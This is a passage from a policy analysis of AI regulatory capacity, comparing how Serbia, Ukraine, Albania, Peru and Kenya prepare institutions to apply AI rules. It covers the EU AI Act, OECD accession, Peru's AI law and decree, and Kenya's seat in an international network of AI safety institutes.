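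Serbia finished screening in 2015, nine years before the AI Act became law. Ukraine's screening ended in autumn 2025, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Обновление состава ЦИК и ускорение реформ* (2026). Its officials could therefore go through the Act with the Commission during screening. The Commission raises newer EU laws with Serbia largely through its yearly enlargement reports. In the 2025 report, it told Serbia to align its legislation with the AI Act, as well as with EU rules on cybersecurity, digital identity and fast networks, according to Mondo's *2025 enlargement package in Brussels what was said about Serbia*.

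The yearly reports give each chapter two grades, one for how well prepared the country is and one for how much progress it made in the past year. A country that starts with very little can make very good progress and still be badly prepared.

### What the AI Act would ask of a new member

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it becomes law in a new member on accession day without a vote in the national parliament. The country must provide the institutions that apply the Act and set the rules on fines. The Act sets no staff numbers, but it requires authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product standards. The staffing figures below are rough, unofficial estimates for a country of Serbia's size.

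| Requirement | What it does | Staff implied |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying authority | Approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems | 2–3, with help from the national accreditation agency |
| Market surveillance authority | Investigates systems on sale, demands documents, orders withdrawals and imposes fines | 8–15, including engineers, lawyers and sector inspectors |
| Single contact point | Answers the Commission, other members and the public | 1–2, inside the market surveillance authority |
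| Notified bodies | Check certain high-risk systems before sale | 5–10 auditors each, usually on a private payroll |
| Regulatory sandbox | Lets developers test new systems under supervision | 3–5, fewer if the country shares one with a neighbour |

The total is 14 to 25 people, excluding the notified bodies, which a state does not have to run itself. Their work would differ from that of evaluators at Britain's institute. Inspectors spend much of their time reviewing companies' documentation and test a system themselves mainly when the documents are not enough.

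A government can quickly complete much of this table on paper by designating existing agencies, without hiring anyone. For example, the telecoms regulator becomes the market surveillance authority, the accreditation agency takes on certification, and an official who already handles EU correspondence becomes the contact point.

### Why laws come before their application

The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier set out the external incentives model in *Governance by conditionality* (2004), a study of the central and eastern European countries then joining the EU. In the model, a government adopts an EU rule if the reward, weighted by its credibility, outweighs the domestic drawbacks of adopting it. Clear conditions and a large, early reward make adoption more likely. The drawbacks grow with the number of domestic actors who lose from the rule and can block it.

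The reward is credible if the government believes that it will get it by complying and won't get it otherwise. In simple notation (not Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's), let $R$ be the value of membership to the government in office and $p$ the amount by which compliance raises the chance of membership. If the country is certain to join, or certain not to, whatever the government does, $p$ is zero and the model predicts no effort.

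Passing a law and applying it have different costs, $C_L$ and $C_A$. Suppose the EU notices with probability $d$ that a government has passed a law without applying it, and then withholds the whole reward. The government's expected gains are

$$\text{law only: } (1-d)pR - C_L$$

$$\text{law and application: } pR - C_L - C_A$$

and it applies the law only if $d\,p\,R > C_A$. The table uses invented values of 100 for membership, 5 for passing a law and 20 for applying it.

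| Credibility ($p$) | Chance of detection ($d$) | Gain from law only | Gain from law and application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | −5 |

In the first row, the government passes the law but doesn't apply it, because the EU is unlikely to notice. In the second, better inspection leads the government to apply the law. In the third, inspection is just as good but membership is less credible, so the government again passes the law without applying it. The model therefore predicts that candidates will pass laws sooner than they apply them, and that the gap will be widest where membership is doubtful but still possible. Inspection can narrow the gap only if the prospect of membership is valuable enough to the government.

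In practice, the EU rarely withholds all rewards over one failing, and a government with good reasons of its own to regulate AI may apply a law without any reward. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier recognised the second possibility and compared their model with two others, in which governments adopt EU rules because they find them legitimate or because they think the rules will solve a problem at home.

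### The "world of dead letters"

In *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2008), Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib studied what happened to EU rules after accession. They built on an earlier project that had followed six labour law directives through the 15 older member states and sorted those countries by how they typically handled EU law. Some put compliance first, some complied when domestic politics allowed, and some neglected even to pass the required national legislation.

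The second study covered the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, which had joined in 2004. It followed three directives on working time and equal treatment through national legislation, enforcement and use in workplaces. The four countries wrote the directives into law fairly well, though how well depended on domestic politics, but they systematically failed to enforce them. Labour inspectorates and courts did not work well enough, and trade unions and other groups were often too weak to help people claim their rights. Falkner and Treib called this pattern the "world of dead letters" and also put two older members, Ireland and Italy, in it.

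The study covers only four countries and three directives, all on employment. Sedelmeier's *After conditionality* (2008) found that, in their first four years of membership, nearly all the new members did better than nearly all the old ones in the EU's records of legal infringements. Both findings can be right, because those records are best at catching missing or late laws. A country could have an excellent record by passing every law on time, even if it inspected nobody.

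The AI Act may be more prone to this problem than labour law. A worker made to work sixty hours a week knows it, but a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may not know that one was used, and so may never complain. An authority that waits for complaints would then receive few, which could look like good compliance.

### The members' own record

Only eight EU members met the August 2025 deadline for designating bodies to enforce the AI Act, so it would be unfair to judge candidates against an EU in which the Act works smoothly. Chowdhury and Das gave no higher figure in April 2026, but some governments have acted since the deadline. Italy, for example, named its two main authorities in a law passed in September 2025. Eight is therefore best read as a minimum for late 2026. Readers can check the current number in the list of national contact points that the Commission must publish, though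 a listing proves only that a member has named one.

The members' delay also distorts international comparisons. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed AI governance in 135 countries and jurisdictions. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, head of a foundation that funds AI projects, attributes roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the index's first edition to the EU AI Act. The data stop in September 2025, when most members had yet to designate the bodies that would enforce the Act, so in many countries nobody could yet enforce these protections, even though they were binding law.

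Still, being late is a different problem for a member than for a candidate. Most members have experienced data protection authorities and product inspectorates that can take on new work, and the Commission can take them to court if they do nothing. A candidate may have to build an inspectorate as well as designate it. A sceptical member government can also hold up a candidate's accession over a technical gap that the Commission would treat as routine in a member.

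### Serbia

Serbia's government adopted a national AI strategy at the end of 2019, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It then founded a state research institute for AI in Novi Sad, issued ethical guidelines and adopted a second strategy, for 2025 to 2030. In December 2024 Belgrade hosted a summit of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that Serbia was chairing. Serbia's ambitions for its software industry and international standing explain these steps better than the EU's conditions for membership do.

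Accession should matter more for an AI law. Serbia's government set up a working group in 2024 to draft one, with the EU's AI Act as an obvious reference. According to Mondo, the European Commission rated Serbia "moderately prepared" in digital transformation and media in its 2025 report, and noted that the country had only partly carried out the previous year's recommendations.

The best evidence on how Serbia handles digital laws comes from a separate EU scheme, the Reform and Growth Facility, which pays the Western Balkan governments when they complete agreed reform steps. Civil society monitors checked 37 steps that Serbia should have finished by the end of 2025. According to NCEU's *First Independent Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026), the Commission had approved three of them in its first payment assessment that January. Eight of the 37 concerned digital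 policy. The Commission had already approved one of these, and the monitors judged that Serbia had achieved one of the other seven, according to the *First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026) by CEP, a Belgrade think tank. CEP describes a "systemic pattern" in digital policy of draft laws at an advanced stage of preparation.

These steps cover digital policy in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but they complicate the incentives explanation. Serbia is far from membership, but it could receive the facility's money within months of meeting specific conditions. If the distance of membership were the whole problem, Serbia should have done better on these steps. Domestic politics may have mattered more. Mass protests began in November 2024, the prime minister resigned two months later, and the country was in political crisis for most of the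 period. Ministries kept producing drafts, but the government and parliament may not have had time to adopt them.

The monitors' findings also do not fit the prediction that laws would be passed but not applied, at least for these reforms, because many of the laws had not yet reached the stage where they could be applied. The European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Serbia* (2026), a resolution adopted in July, describes the more familiar problem across all policy areas, a "persistent gap between legislative alignment and effective implementation".

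Serbia also shows how the EU can weaken its own incentive. Novosti's *NOVI ŠEF DELEGACIJE EU U SRBIJI* reports that the Commission has repeated that Serbia meets the technical benchmarks for opening cluster 3, which contains the AI rules. The member states have not opened it. The EU's main concerns are the courts, the media, corruption and foreign policy. 24 Chasa's *ЕК* reports that Serbia has opened 22 of 35 chapters and provisionally closed two, and that its alignment with EU foreign policy fell from 67 per cent in 2025 to 63 per cent in 2026. Serbian officials who work on AI could reasonably conclude that a better AI law would not bring membership any closer. In the model, $p$ is close to zero for their part of the work.

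At the presentation of the 2026 report, the chargé d'affaires of the EU delegation in Serbia said that technical alignment could not make up for democratic backsliding. A regulator that can search companies' systems and impose fines is only as trustworthy as the courts that review it. If the EU rewarded Serbia for digital laws while its judiciary deteriorated, it might get the "dead letters" that Falkner and Treib found, laws that are adopted but not enforced.

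The elections of 25 October 2026 may change how Serbia weighs the benefits of EU membership against the reforms it requires. A student movement's list decisively beat the coalition of Aleksandar Vučić, the country's long-time leader. The movement wants stronger courts and less corruption, so the reforms that matter most to the EU have probably become politically easier. But the movement may not value membership very highly. Its foreign policy programme describes the EU as Serbia's most important economic partner without expressly committing to membership, according to iDNES.cz's *Ukrajina musí zrychlit, jestli chce do EU*.

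### Ukraine

Ukraine decided to begin with voluntary tools and legislate later. Its digital ministry published a roadmap in 2023 and a fuller plan, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*, in June 2024. In the first stage, companies get guidance, a method for assessing a system's effects on human rights, voluntary codes of conduct and a sandbox. In the second, parliament passes a law based on the AI Act. The ministry argued that this order would give companies time to prepare, keep them competitive, and give the state time to build the capacity to regulate.

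Ukraine has put part of the first stage in place. Fourteen companies signed a voluntary code in December 2024, and the ministry has opened a sandbox where developers of AI and blockchain products can test them under supervision and get advice on the rules they will have to meet. The sandbox also lets officials see how real systems work before they have to write binding rules for them. That could make Ukraine's approach less likely to end in an empty law than Serbia's, which centres on a draft.

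Voluntary tools can also be symbolic, however. Signing a code takes a company almost no effort, and officials can hold a launch event for a sandbox without testing any products in it. The useful evidence would be how many products have gone through the sandbox, what their developers changed, and whether officials altered their guidance as a result, none of which can be learned from a list of signatories.

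Ukraine's decision to wait is consistent with the external incentives model, even though few governments have a stronger reason to want membership and a quick AI law would have been an easy way to please Brussels. Negotiations had not yet reached the subject. Ukraine opened its first cluster on 15 June 2026, a second on 14 July, and clusters 2 and 3, which contain most of what the AI Act depends on, only on 13 October, as Slovo i Dilo reports. A law passed in 2024 would have imposed its burdens years earlier without bringing membership any closer. Waiting is also consistent with the ministry's own explanation, so we can't tell from the timing which was the real motive.

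Ukraine wants to finish negotiating by the end of 2028, and the Commission has said the country will need to speed up its reforms. Ukraine's prime minister listed digital policy among ten chapters with good or very good progress in the 2026 report, according to Finance.ua's *Україна виконала умови для відкриття всіх переговорних кластерів щодо вступу до ЄС*. He has an obvious interest in a favourable summary, and the grades measure progress over a year, not readiness.

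EU membership has become a more credible prospect, but that credibility could fall again. The European Commission said in late 2025 that its current term was the first since 2010–2014 in which enlargement was a realistic possibility. Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* reports that Montenegro could finish negotiations as early as December 2026 and sign an accession treaty in June 2027. It would be the first country to join since Croatia in 2013, and its accession would give other candidates better evidence that the EU keeps its promises. However, every member state must ratify each accession treaty, and *EU Accession Tracker Q2 2026* (2026), from the Kyiv research centre KSE Institute, warns that France's 2027 presidential election could bring a decisively anti-EU force to power.

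The war limits what Ukraine can build in the meantime. The country has many good software engineers and a digital ministry that has made many public services available on phones, but the army and arms manufacturers need the same engineers, and many people have left the country. The state has only recently restored competitive recruitment for civil servants and has more than 2,500 judges' posts to fill, according to Slovo i Dilo. An AI authority would be recruiting in the same years, and companies would challenge its decisions in courts that are short of judges.

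The war also means that much of Ukraine's most important AI is military, which these rules don't cover. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the ministry's white paper excludes defence too. A Ukrainian regulator could therefore check a recruitment tool but not a drone that picks its own targets. Companies that sell the same vision software to farmers and the army will find it difficult to separate civilian from military uses.

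### The capacity test for both

The table applies the five questions to AI supervision, the function that the AI Act requires. As before, "not found" does not mean "no".

| Question | Serbia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two strategies and a group drafting a law. Statute creating an AI supervisor: not found. | A white paper and a voluntary code. Statute creating an AI supervisor: not found. |
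| Money spent | Not found. | Not found. |
| Technical staff in post | Researchers at the Novi Sad institute. AI inspectors: not found. | Technical staff at the digital ministry. AI inspectors: not found. |
| Published technical output | Academic research. Evaluation report on a named system: not found. | Guidance for companies. Evaluation report on a named system: not found. |
| Decisions changed | Not found. | Not found. |

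These results are poor, but they are not evidence of decoupling, which requires a formal structure that daily work can depart from. Neither country claims to have an AI supervisor yet. Serbia has not finished its AI law, and Ukraine deliberately postponed its own. The prediction that countries adopt laws before they apply them therefore remains untested for AI rules in both countries.

Serbia and Ukraine both have technical people who work outside any regulator. Researchers in Novi Sad or engineers in Kyiv could test systems for a future authority, as the university lecturer did in the Tarvian example. This would require a budget, a contract and some protection against conflicts of interest, because an institute whose job is to promote AI may be reluctant to publish a damaging result.

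The answers should change before either country closes chapter 10. An executed budget for the market surveillance authority and a list of its technical staff would be much better evidence of readiness than the text of a law. The Commission could ask for both as closing benchmarks. In the model, this would raise $d$, the chance that the Commission notices that a law is not being applied.

### What the 2026 delay changes

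In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. The duties for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

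The delay gives a candidate a good reason to wait. A parliament that had copied the original Act in 2025 would already need to amend its law, and the missing technical standards would have left companies unsure how to comply. The delay also makes early effort harder to reward. Until December 2027 the Commission can't compare a candidate's handling of most high-risk systems with normal practice in the EU, because that practice doesn't exist yet. It can check texts, designations and budgets, but if it checks only the first two, candidates have a strong reason to concentrate on those.

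The delay doesn't make Ukraine's start easier, though. Even if negotiations end on schedule in 2028, ratification will take longer, so both sets of duties should be in force before the country joins. Current members will have had a year or more to make their early mistakes, but Ukraine would have to apply the rules from its first day unless its treaty included a transition period. Its authority would need to recruit well before then, because inspectors hired at accession would be of little use that year.

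Supporters of early alignment reply that firms avoid an expensive redesign later if they build record-keeping and human oversight into a product from the beginning. Firms that sell in the EU also have to meet its rules whether or not their own country joins. This is a strong argument for giving companies guidance early, but a weaker one for an early statute. A Serbian company that sells only at home would pay to comply years before it saw any benefit from membership. If there were no functioning authority, it would have nobody to ask what the law meant, and careless companies would ignore the law while careful ones paid to comply.

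Ukraine's sequence addresses most of the concern, provided that the country keeps to a timetable. Companies can practise now, and parliament can pass a law once the standards exist and the authority has staff. The risk is that the voluntary stage lasts too long, because companies would be happy for it to continue and a ministry occupied with a war might let it. The law and the hiring would then be left to the last months before accession.

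### A virtual minister and a treaty

Albania has taken the most conspicuous step of any candidate. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a chatbot with the image of a woman in traditional dress, as a minister who would rid public procurement of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's online services portal. The president's decree made Rama legally accountable for the virtual minister.

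The AI Act does not require an AI minister. It also does not list procurement as a high-risk use, so its strictest duties would not necessarily apply to such a system. Whether Diella reduces corruption would depend on things like which decisions the software makes, who can change its instructions and whether a losing bidder can appeal. Babel reports that Albania has opened every negotiating cluster in just over a year and provisionally closed four chapters. Hundreds of officials, little known outside Albania, made that progress by comparing statutes.

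Signing the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is a more conventional way to show commitment. The Council is separate from the EU, and its convention was the first binding international treaty on AI. Georgia and Moldova signed it on the day it opened in September 2024, and Montenegro and Ukraine followed. None of the four had ratified it by the end of 2025, and Serbia had not signed. The Council's treaty office keeps a public list that would show any later ratification.

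A minister can sign a treaty at a conference, but ratification usually needs a vote in parliament and makes the obligations binding once the treaty is in force. The convention also requires each party to have an effective way to oversee compliance. A candidate that ratified early would therefore face the same shortage of inspectors as under the AI Act, but ratifying would not bring it EU money or membership. The EU signed in 2024 and intends to carry out the convention mainly through the AI Act, so candidates have little reason to build a separate system for it.

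## Peru: a binding AI law in a country seeking OECD membership

Unlike Serbia and Ukraine, Peru already has an AI law in force, with prohibitions, a list of high-risk uses and a responsible authority. It also wants to join the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies. But the OECD does not require members to have an AI law, so its membership conditions cannot explain Peru's law as directly as the EU's would explain a Serbian or Ukrainian one.

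### How a country joins the OECD

The OECD's council of member states opened accession discussions with Peru and five other countries in January 2022 and adopted a roadmap for Peru that June (OECD, 2022). Under the roadmap, Peru first had to submit an Initial Memorandum comparing its laws and practices with every OECD legal instrument that applies to all members. It did so in June 2023, according to *Peru highlights trade policy progress before OECD*, a report by the state news agency Andina.

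More than twenty committees then review the candidate, each in its own field, such as health, fisheries or digital policy. Each committee judges whether the country is willing and able to implement the OECD's instruments and how its policies compare with members' best practice. It can list laws and reforms that the country must adopt before the review ends. Once satisfied, it writes a formal opinion. The council receives all the opinions together and decides whether to invite the country to join.

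There is no fixed deadline, and reviews can take years. OECD (2026) reports that the committee on regulatory policy discussed Peru in April 2024 and April 2025, and agreed to publish its report in January 2026. Andina's *Foreign Affairs Ministry* (2026) reports that seven of 23 committees had finished by June 2026. The digital committee, which deals with AI, was not among them.

The OECD's accession discussions are confidential in principle, and only its council sees the final evaluations. So outsiders can't easily find out whether an OECD committee has asked Peru for AI rules, whereas they can read the EU's grades for Serbia every year.

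### What the OECD expects on AI

The main instrument is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It sets out five principles for trustworthy AI, covering shared benefits, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments: invest in research, support the wider conditions for AI, shape a suitable policy environment, train people and cooperate internationally. None of these recommendations is to pass an AI statute. *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the instrument as non-binding but a political commitment.

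The roadmap's broader criterion for the digital committee is that Peru should have effective policies, institutions and legal frameworks that encourage responsible use of digital technology, "in particular trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". An AI law would help Peru meet this criterion, but a good strategy and competent sector regulators might help as much.

Joining the EU would make the AI Act binding in Serbia or Ukraine, but OECD accession would not turn the Recommendation into Peruvian law. The OECD relies on peer review, in which officials from other countries question the candidate's officials and recommend changes. Its leverage is greatest before accession. Afterwards, its committees can ask the new member to report back but cannot take it to court.

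### The law and its regulation

Peru published Law 31814 in its official gazette in July 2023, according to a document from the Congreso de la República. The law consists mostly of general principles. The more important and detailed rules are in Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, the regulation that followed two years later, according to *Informe legislativo 18* by CELE, a research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires.

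The prime minister's office published the decree, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025), in September 2025. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), an alert from the law firm Osterling. The decree prohibits some uses of AI, allows high-risk uses under conditions, and classifies the rest as acceptable risk. *IA en el Perú* (2025), a paper from the Peruvian digital rights group Hiperderecho, describes this last class as residual.

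The prohibited uses are:

- deceiving or manipulating people so that they cannot make an informed decision;
- giving civilian systems the ability to kill without human supervision;
- mass surveillance that has no legal basis or that disproportionately affects fundamental rights;
- inferring traits such as ethnicity, political opinion or sexual orientation from biometric data, and scoring people in ways that lead to discrimination;
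- identifying people biometrically in real time in public spaces in order to categorise them;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile of their personality.

The ban on real-time identification has wide exceptions. Police may use the technology in preliminary investigations of offences including murder, kidnapping, aggravated robbery, extortion, corruption, money laundering, illegal mining and organised crime. These include many of the crimes for which police would most want it, so the exceptions may matter more in practice than the ban.

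The high-risk list includes systems that run critical infrastructure, assess schoolchildren, hire or dismiss workers, decide who gets social benefits or health care, and evaluate creditworthiness. A company that uses such a system must tell users what it does, keep records of its data sources and logic, and have trained staff who can stop or overrule it. Public bodies have these transparency and oversight duties too, and must also audit a system's security before and during use and publish the source code of AI systems that public money has paid for.

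Public bodies must also analyse the impact of a high-risk system before they develop or deploy it. The analysis is voluntary for companies, and the government promises only to promote recognition for those that do it. A private bank can therefore deploy a credit-scoring system without first studying whether it discriminates.

The prohibitions applied from January 2026, but the decree phases in most of the other duties:

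| Deadline | Public bodies | Companies that use AI in |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Central government, Congress, courts and autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
| September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, the social health insurer and public companies | Transport, commerce and labour |
| September 2028 | Larger municipalities | Manufacturing, agriculture, energy and mining |
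| September 2029 | | All other sectors |

Small firms have two years to comply and micro-businesses have three. Smaller municipalities may decide whether to comply, according to their resources and capacity. This is sensible because a village council has no one to audit an algorithm, but it also means that some Peruvians will have weaker protection from their local government than others.

### An authority without fines or new money

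The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, a unit of the prime minister's office, is responsible for the AI law. It can require information, send recommendations and warnings, and issue binding opinions on what the AI rules mean. It cannot impose fines, and if it finds a breach, it passes the case to another body, such as the data protection authority, the consumer and competition agency or, for misconduct by officials, the comptroller general. A bill before Peru's Congress would make breaches of the AI law and its regulation punishable under the rules for each sector, which suggests at least one legislator considers the present powers too weak.

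The decree finances all of this from existing budgets, with no additional money from the treasury, and does not set a staffing level. The secretariat also has to promote AI, run a sandbox for developers, train officials and support public bodies that build systems, which will leave its staff less time for supervision.

In the table below, "open" marks a question whose answer is not in the law or the decree. Answering it would require accounts, staff lists and case files.

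| Question | Peru |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute names the authority. It can require information but must leave penalties to others. |
| Money spent | No new money. Spending on AI supervision: open. |
| Technical staff in post | No required number. Inspectors or evaluators in post: open. |
| Published technical output | The authority must issue guidelines and report to Congress every March. Evaluation of a named system: open. |
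| Decisions changed | Open. The first phased duties took effect only in September 2026. |

Peru has a stronger legal basis than Serbia and Ukraine, but its results on the remaining questions will depend heavily on the next year or two. Enforcement will be hard to count, because the data protection authority might record a penalty for a discriminatory hiring system without mentioning the AI law. The secretariat could solve this by publishing a list of the cases it refers and their outcomes. Two deadlines are easier to check. The secretariat had to approve ethical guidelines by about mid-2026, and the prime minister's office had to approve a national AI strategy by September.

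There is some evidence that the secretariat has legal skill, though testing a credit-scoring model takes different staff. In late 2025 a member of Congress proposed adding the words "progressive" and "rights-protecting" to the law's description of Peru's AI ecosystem. According to *Opinión sobre el Proyecto de Ley N° 13553/2025-CR* (Peñares Flores, 2026), a legal opinion from the prime minister's office, the secretariat objected that the change was merely declaratory and created no new duty, power or legal consequence.

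In his foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar calls Peru's law one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. This is a fair description of the law's coverage but overstates the protection it offers, because companies can skip the impact analysis and the authority has no power to punish them.

### Three explanations for the law

#### OECD accession

The law's timing and wording fit Peru's bid for OECD membership. Peru submitted its Initial Memorandum in June 2023 and published the AI law a month later. The bill, in the Congreso de la República's *Texto Sustitutorio* (2023), defines AI as a general-purpose technology with the potential to improve people's well-being and contribute to sustainable global economic activity. This is close to a translation of the background note that the OECD publishes with its Recommendation. The decree also directs public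 bodies to encourage their staff to follow the OECD's AI principles, which it mentions by name.

But Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* records that Peru endorsed those principles on 22 May 2019, the day the OECD adopted them. Peru therefore had a reason to use OECD language well before it became a candidate. The decree's preamble gives only Peruvian law as grounds for adopting it and never mentions accession. The law was also not enough to complete the digital committee's review, which was unfinished three years later. The drafters clearly read OECD documents, but that doesn't prove they wrote the law to gain membership.

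#### The pull of EU law

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for other countries through the size of its market. It can work through companies, which apply EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, or through governments, which copy the rules into their own law.

EU influence is unmistakable in the decree but hard to see in the 2023 law, which predates the final AI Act by a year, although the Commission's proposal had been public since 2021. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The decree repeats this wording, including the exception, but classifies the systems as high-risk instead of banning them, so Peruvian employers can use them under conditions. The gazette prints the borrowed sentence as a continuation of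 a clause about medical records, without its own letter in the list, which may be a sign of hurried drafting. The decree's exceptions for systems that detect financial fraud and for those that help police assess evidence of a crime also follow the Act closely.

The decree's definition of an AI system is weaker evidence. It matches the OECD's, but the EU also adopted that definition (OECD, 2024), so the drafters could have taken it from either.

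However, the decree's wording could resemble the AI Act's without any market pressure. Copying the Act does not give Peruvian exporters easier access to Europe. Officials who needed a detailed text within a couple of years and found one ready would have produced much the same decree. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that has studied AI governance in Latin America, argues that governments there often use international documents as templates because little else is available.

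#### Imitation within the region

Regional copying has the least support of the three explanations, because Peru acted before its neighbours. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation*, which summarises an analysis by the International Bar Association, mentions AI legislation in Peru, Chile, Brazil and El Salvador. Peru's 2023 law is the earliest, and El Salvador did not enact one until 2025. The drafters of Peru's decree could have consulted the Brazilian and Chilean bills, but the drafters in all three countries were working from the EU's model. A phrase or institution that Peru shares with Brazil or Chile but not with the EU would be evidence of regional copying. Technopolis notes that Latin America has no region-wide body to coordinate AI governance.

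### Why Brazil and Chile cannot settle it

Brazil became an OECD candidate on the same day as Peru and had also endorsed the AI principles in 2019. Its Senate passed a risk-based AI bill in December 2024, but the bill is still pending in the lower house. Chile has a stalled bill that would classify systems by risk, impose stricter duties on high-risk uses and create sandboxes, even though it has been an OECD member since 2010 and has no accession to seek.

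Brazil's experience suggests that candidacy is not enough to get an AI law passed, and Chile's suggests that a government may want one without being a candidate. Neither case rules out that accession helped in Peru. All three countries trade with the EU, follow the OECD's principles and can read each other's drafts, so the comparison includes no country free of those influences. Adding the other candidates of January 2022 would help very little, because Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania were already in the EU and must apply the AI Act anyway, which leaves only Argentina.

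Peru's domestic procedure may explain better than any foreign influence why it finished before Brazil and Chile. Its Congress passed a short law of principles, which few people had reason to oppose, and the executive later added the detailed rules by decree. Brazil and Chile put the contested duties in their bills, where companies and legislators can fight over each one.

### Do EU rules travel with the product?

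If companies apply the EU's AI Act worldwide, Peruvians could benefit from it even if their own authority did nothing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about whether companies will do this.

Christoph (2026) argues that companies can split AI compliance by market. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, made firms rebuild the systems that store and process data, and it then made no sense to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI provider can instead use the same trained model everywhere and vary the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and others only the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where EU rules might require changes to the model itself.

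Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would follow it globally. The code contains safety measures that apply to the model, not to each product built on it, and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different duties. If a second, thinner set of documents costs a company $20,000 a year and saves it $100,000 in countries with weak rules, the company will keep two sets. But training a second, less safe model might cost millions and save almost nothing. Iradukunda's argument has a limit, because a company can keep the same model everywhere and still vary the filters around it from country to country.

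Peru's decree deals mainly with notices to users, records and human oversight, which a supplier can provide in one country and not in another. A foreign supplier has little commercial reason to extend its European paperwork to a clinic in Lima, so these protections depend on Peru's own authority. Protection against a model that helps someone make a weapon would come from the developer's safety work, which would benefit Peru about as much if it had no AI law.

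### The charge of regulatory imperialism

In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, Bhatti (2026) calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". She argues that poorer countries had no say in writing these rules, adopt them under economic pressure and lack the staff to apply them, and that compliance burdens their small firms. She writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with a foundation whose supporters include large technology companies, which would generally prefer lighter rules.

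Her best evidence concerns data protection. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose laws it considers adequate, which gives other governments a reason to copy the GDPR. Yet of the 16 adequacy decisions she counts, only two went to countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay. Kenya wrote a similar law with EU support but had not received a decision. Her figures on economic damage are less convincing. She cites falls in output in South Africa and Indonesia between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR applied only from May 2018, so laws copied from it can't have caused most of the decline.

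EU leaders reply that other countries adopt these rules because they share the values behind them. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, argued this in a 2022 speech, though Bhatti points out that he also credited Europe's economic power. The EU has an interest in making this argument, since its own firms benefit when foreign markets follow familiar rules. Lawyers in the International Bar Association's analysis argue more practically that the EU's approach suits the legal culture in parts of Latin America, but they agree with Bhatti that its requirements could overstretch regulators and small companies.

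Like Bhatti, Dhar objects to a few governments setting standards that other countries bear the burden of meeting. But Bhatti wants more flexible rules, while Dhar wants stronger protections in poorer countries, which he thinks lack bargaining power rather than legal skill.

The charge that Peru was coerced into its AI rules is weak. The AI Act offers no equivalent of an adequacy decision, and Peru freely changed what it borrowed. It made impact analysis voluntary for companies, allowed emotion recognition at work and left out fines. These changes reduce the burden on local firms, which is Bhatti's concern, but also remove much of the protection Dhar wants.

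## Kenya: a seat in the international network before a national institute

Kenya has no AI law, but Kenyan researchers have helped produce two international evaluations of AI models, whereas Peru passed an AI law before its authority had published any evaluations. The Kenyan researchers took part through the Network, which Kenya joined as a founding member in November 2024. Kenya is still the only African member.

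### What Kenya had when it joined

Ambassador Philip Thigo, the government's special envoy for technology, represented Kenya at the network's launch in San Francisco, according to Mabonga's article on the state news agency's website, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The article mentions no Kenyan institute, staff or budget.

The Swahili chapter of a joint test published in July 2025 credits "Kenya AISI", and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) refers to Kenya's AI Safety Institute. But no statute, decree or cabinet order founding such an institute has come to light, nor has a staff list or a budget. These documents may exist unpublished, since a ministry can set up a small unit with an internal memo.

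Australia has been more open about who did its share of the testing. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names the research groups it drew on, including the Gradient Institute and Data61, which is part of the national science agency.

### What a seat provides

Members meet about once or twice a year. In San Francisco they spent two days discussing AI-generated content, how to test general models and how to assess the risks of advanced systems. They met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December, when Britain became the Network's coordinator, according to the UK Government. Members also share test sets, software and instructions for marking results, and divide the work of testing the same models in joint exercises.

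The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise before the San Francisco meeting (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Kenya therefore joined a programme that three better-resourced members had already begun to design.

#### The test in ten languages

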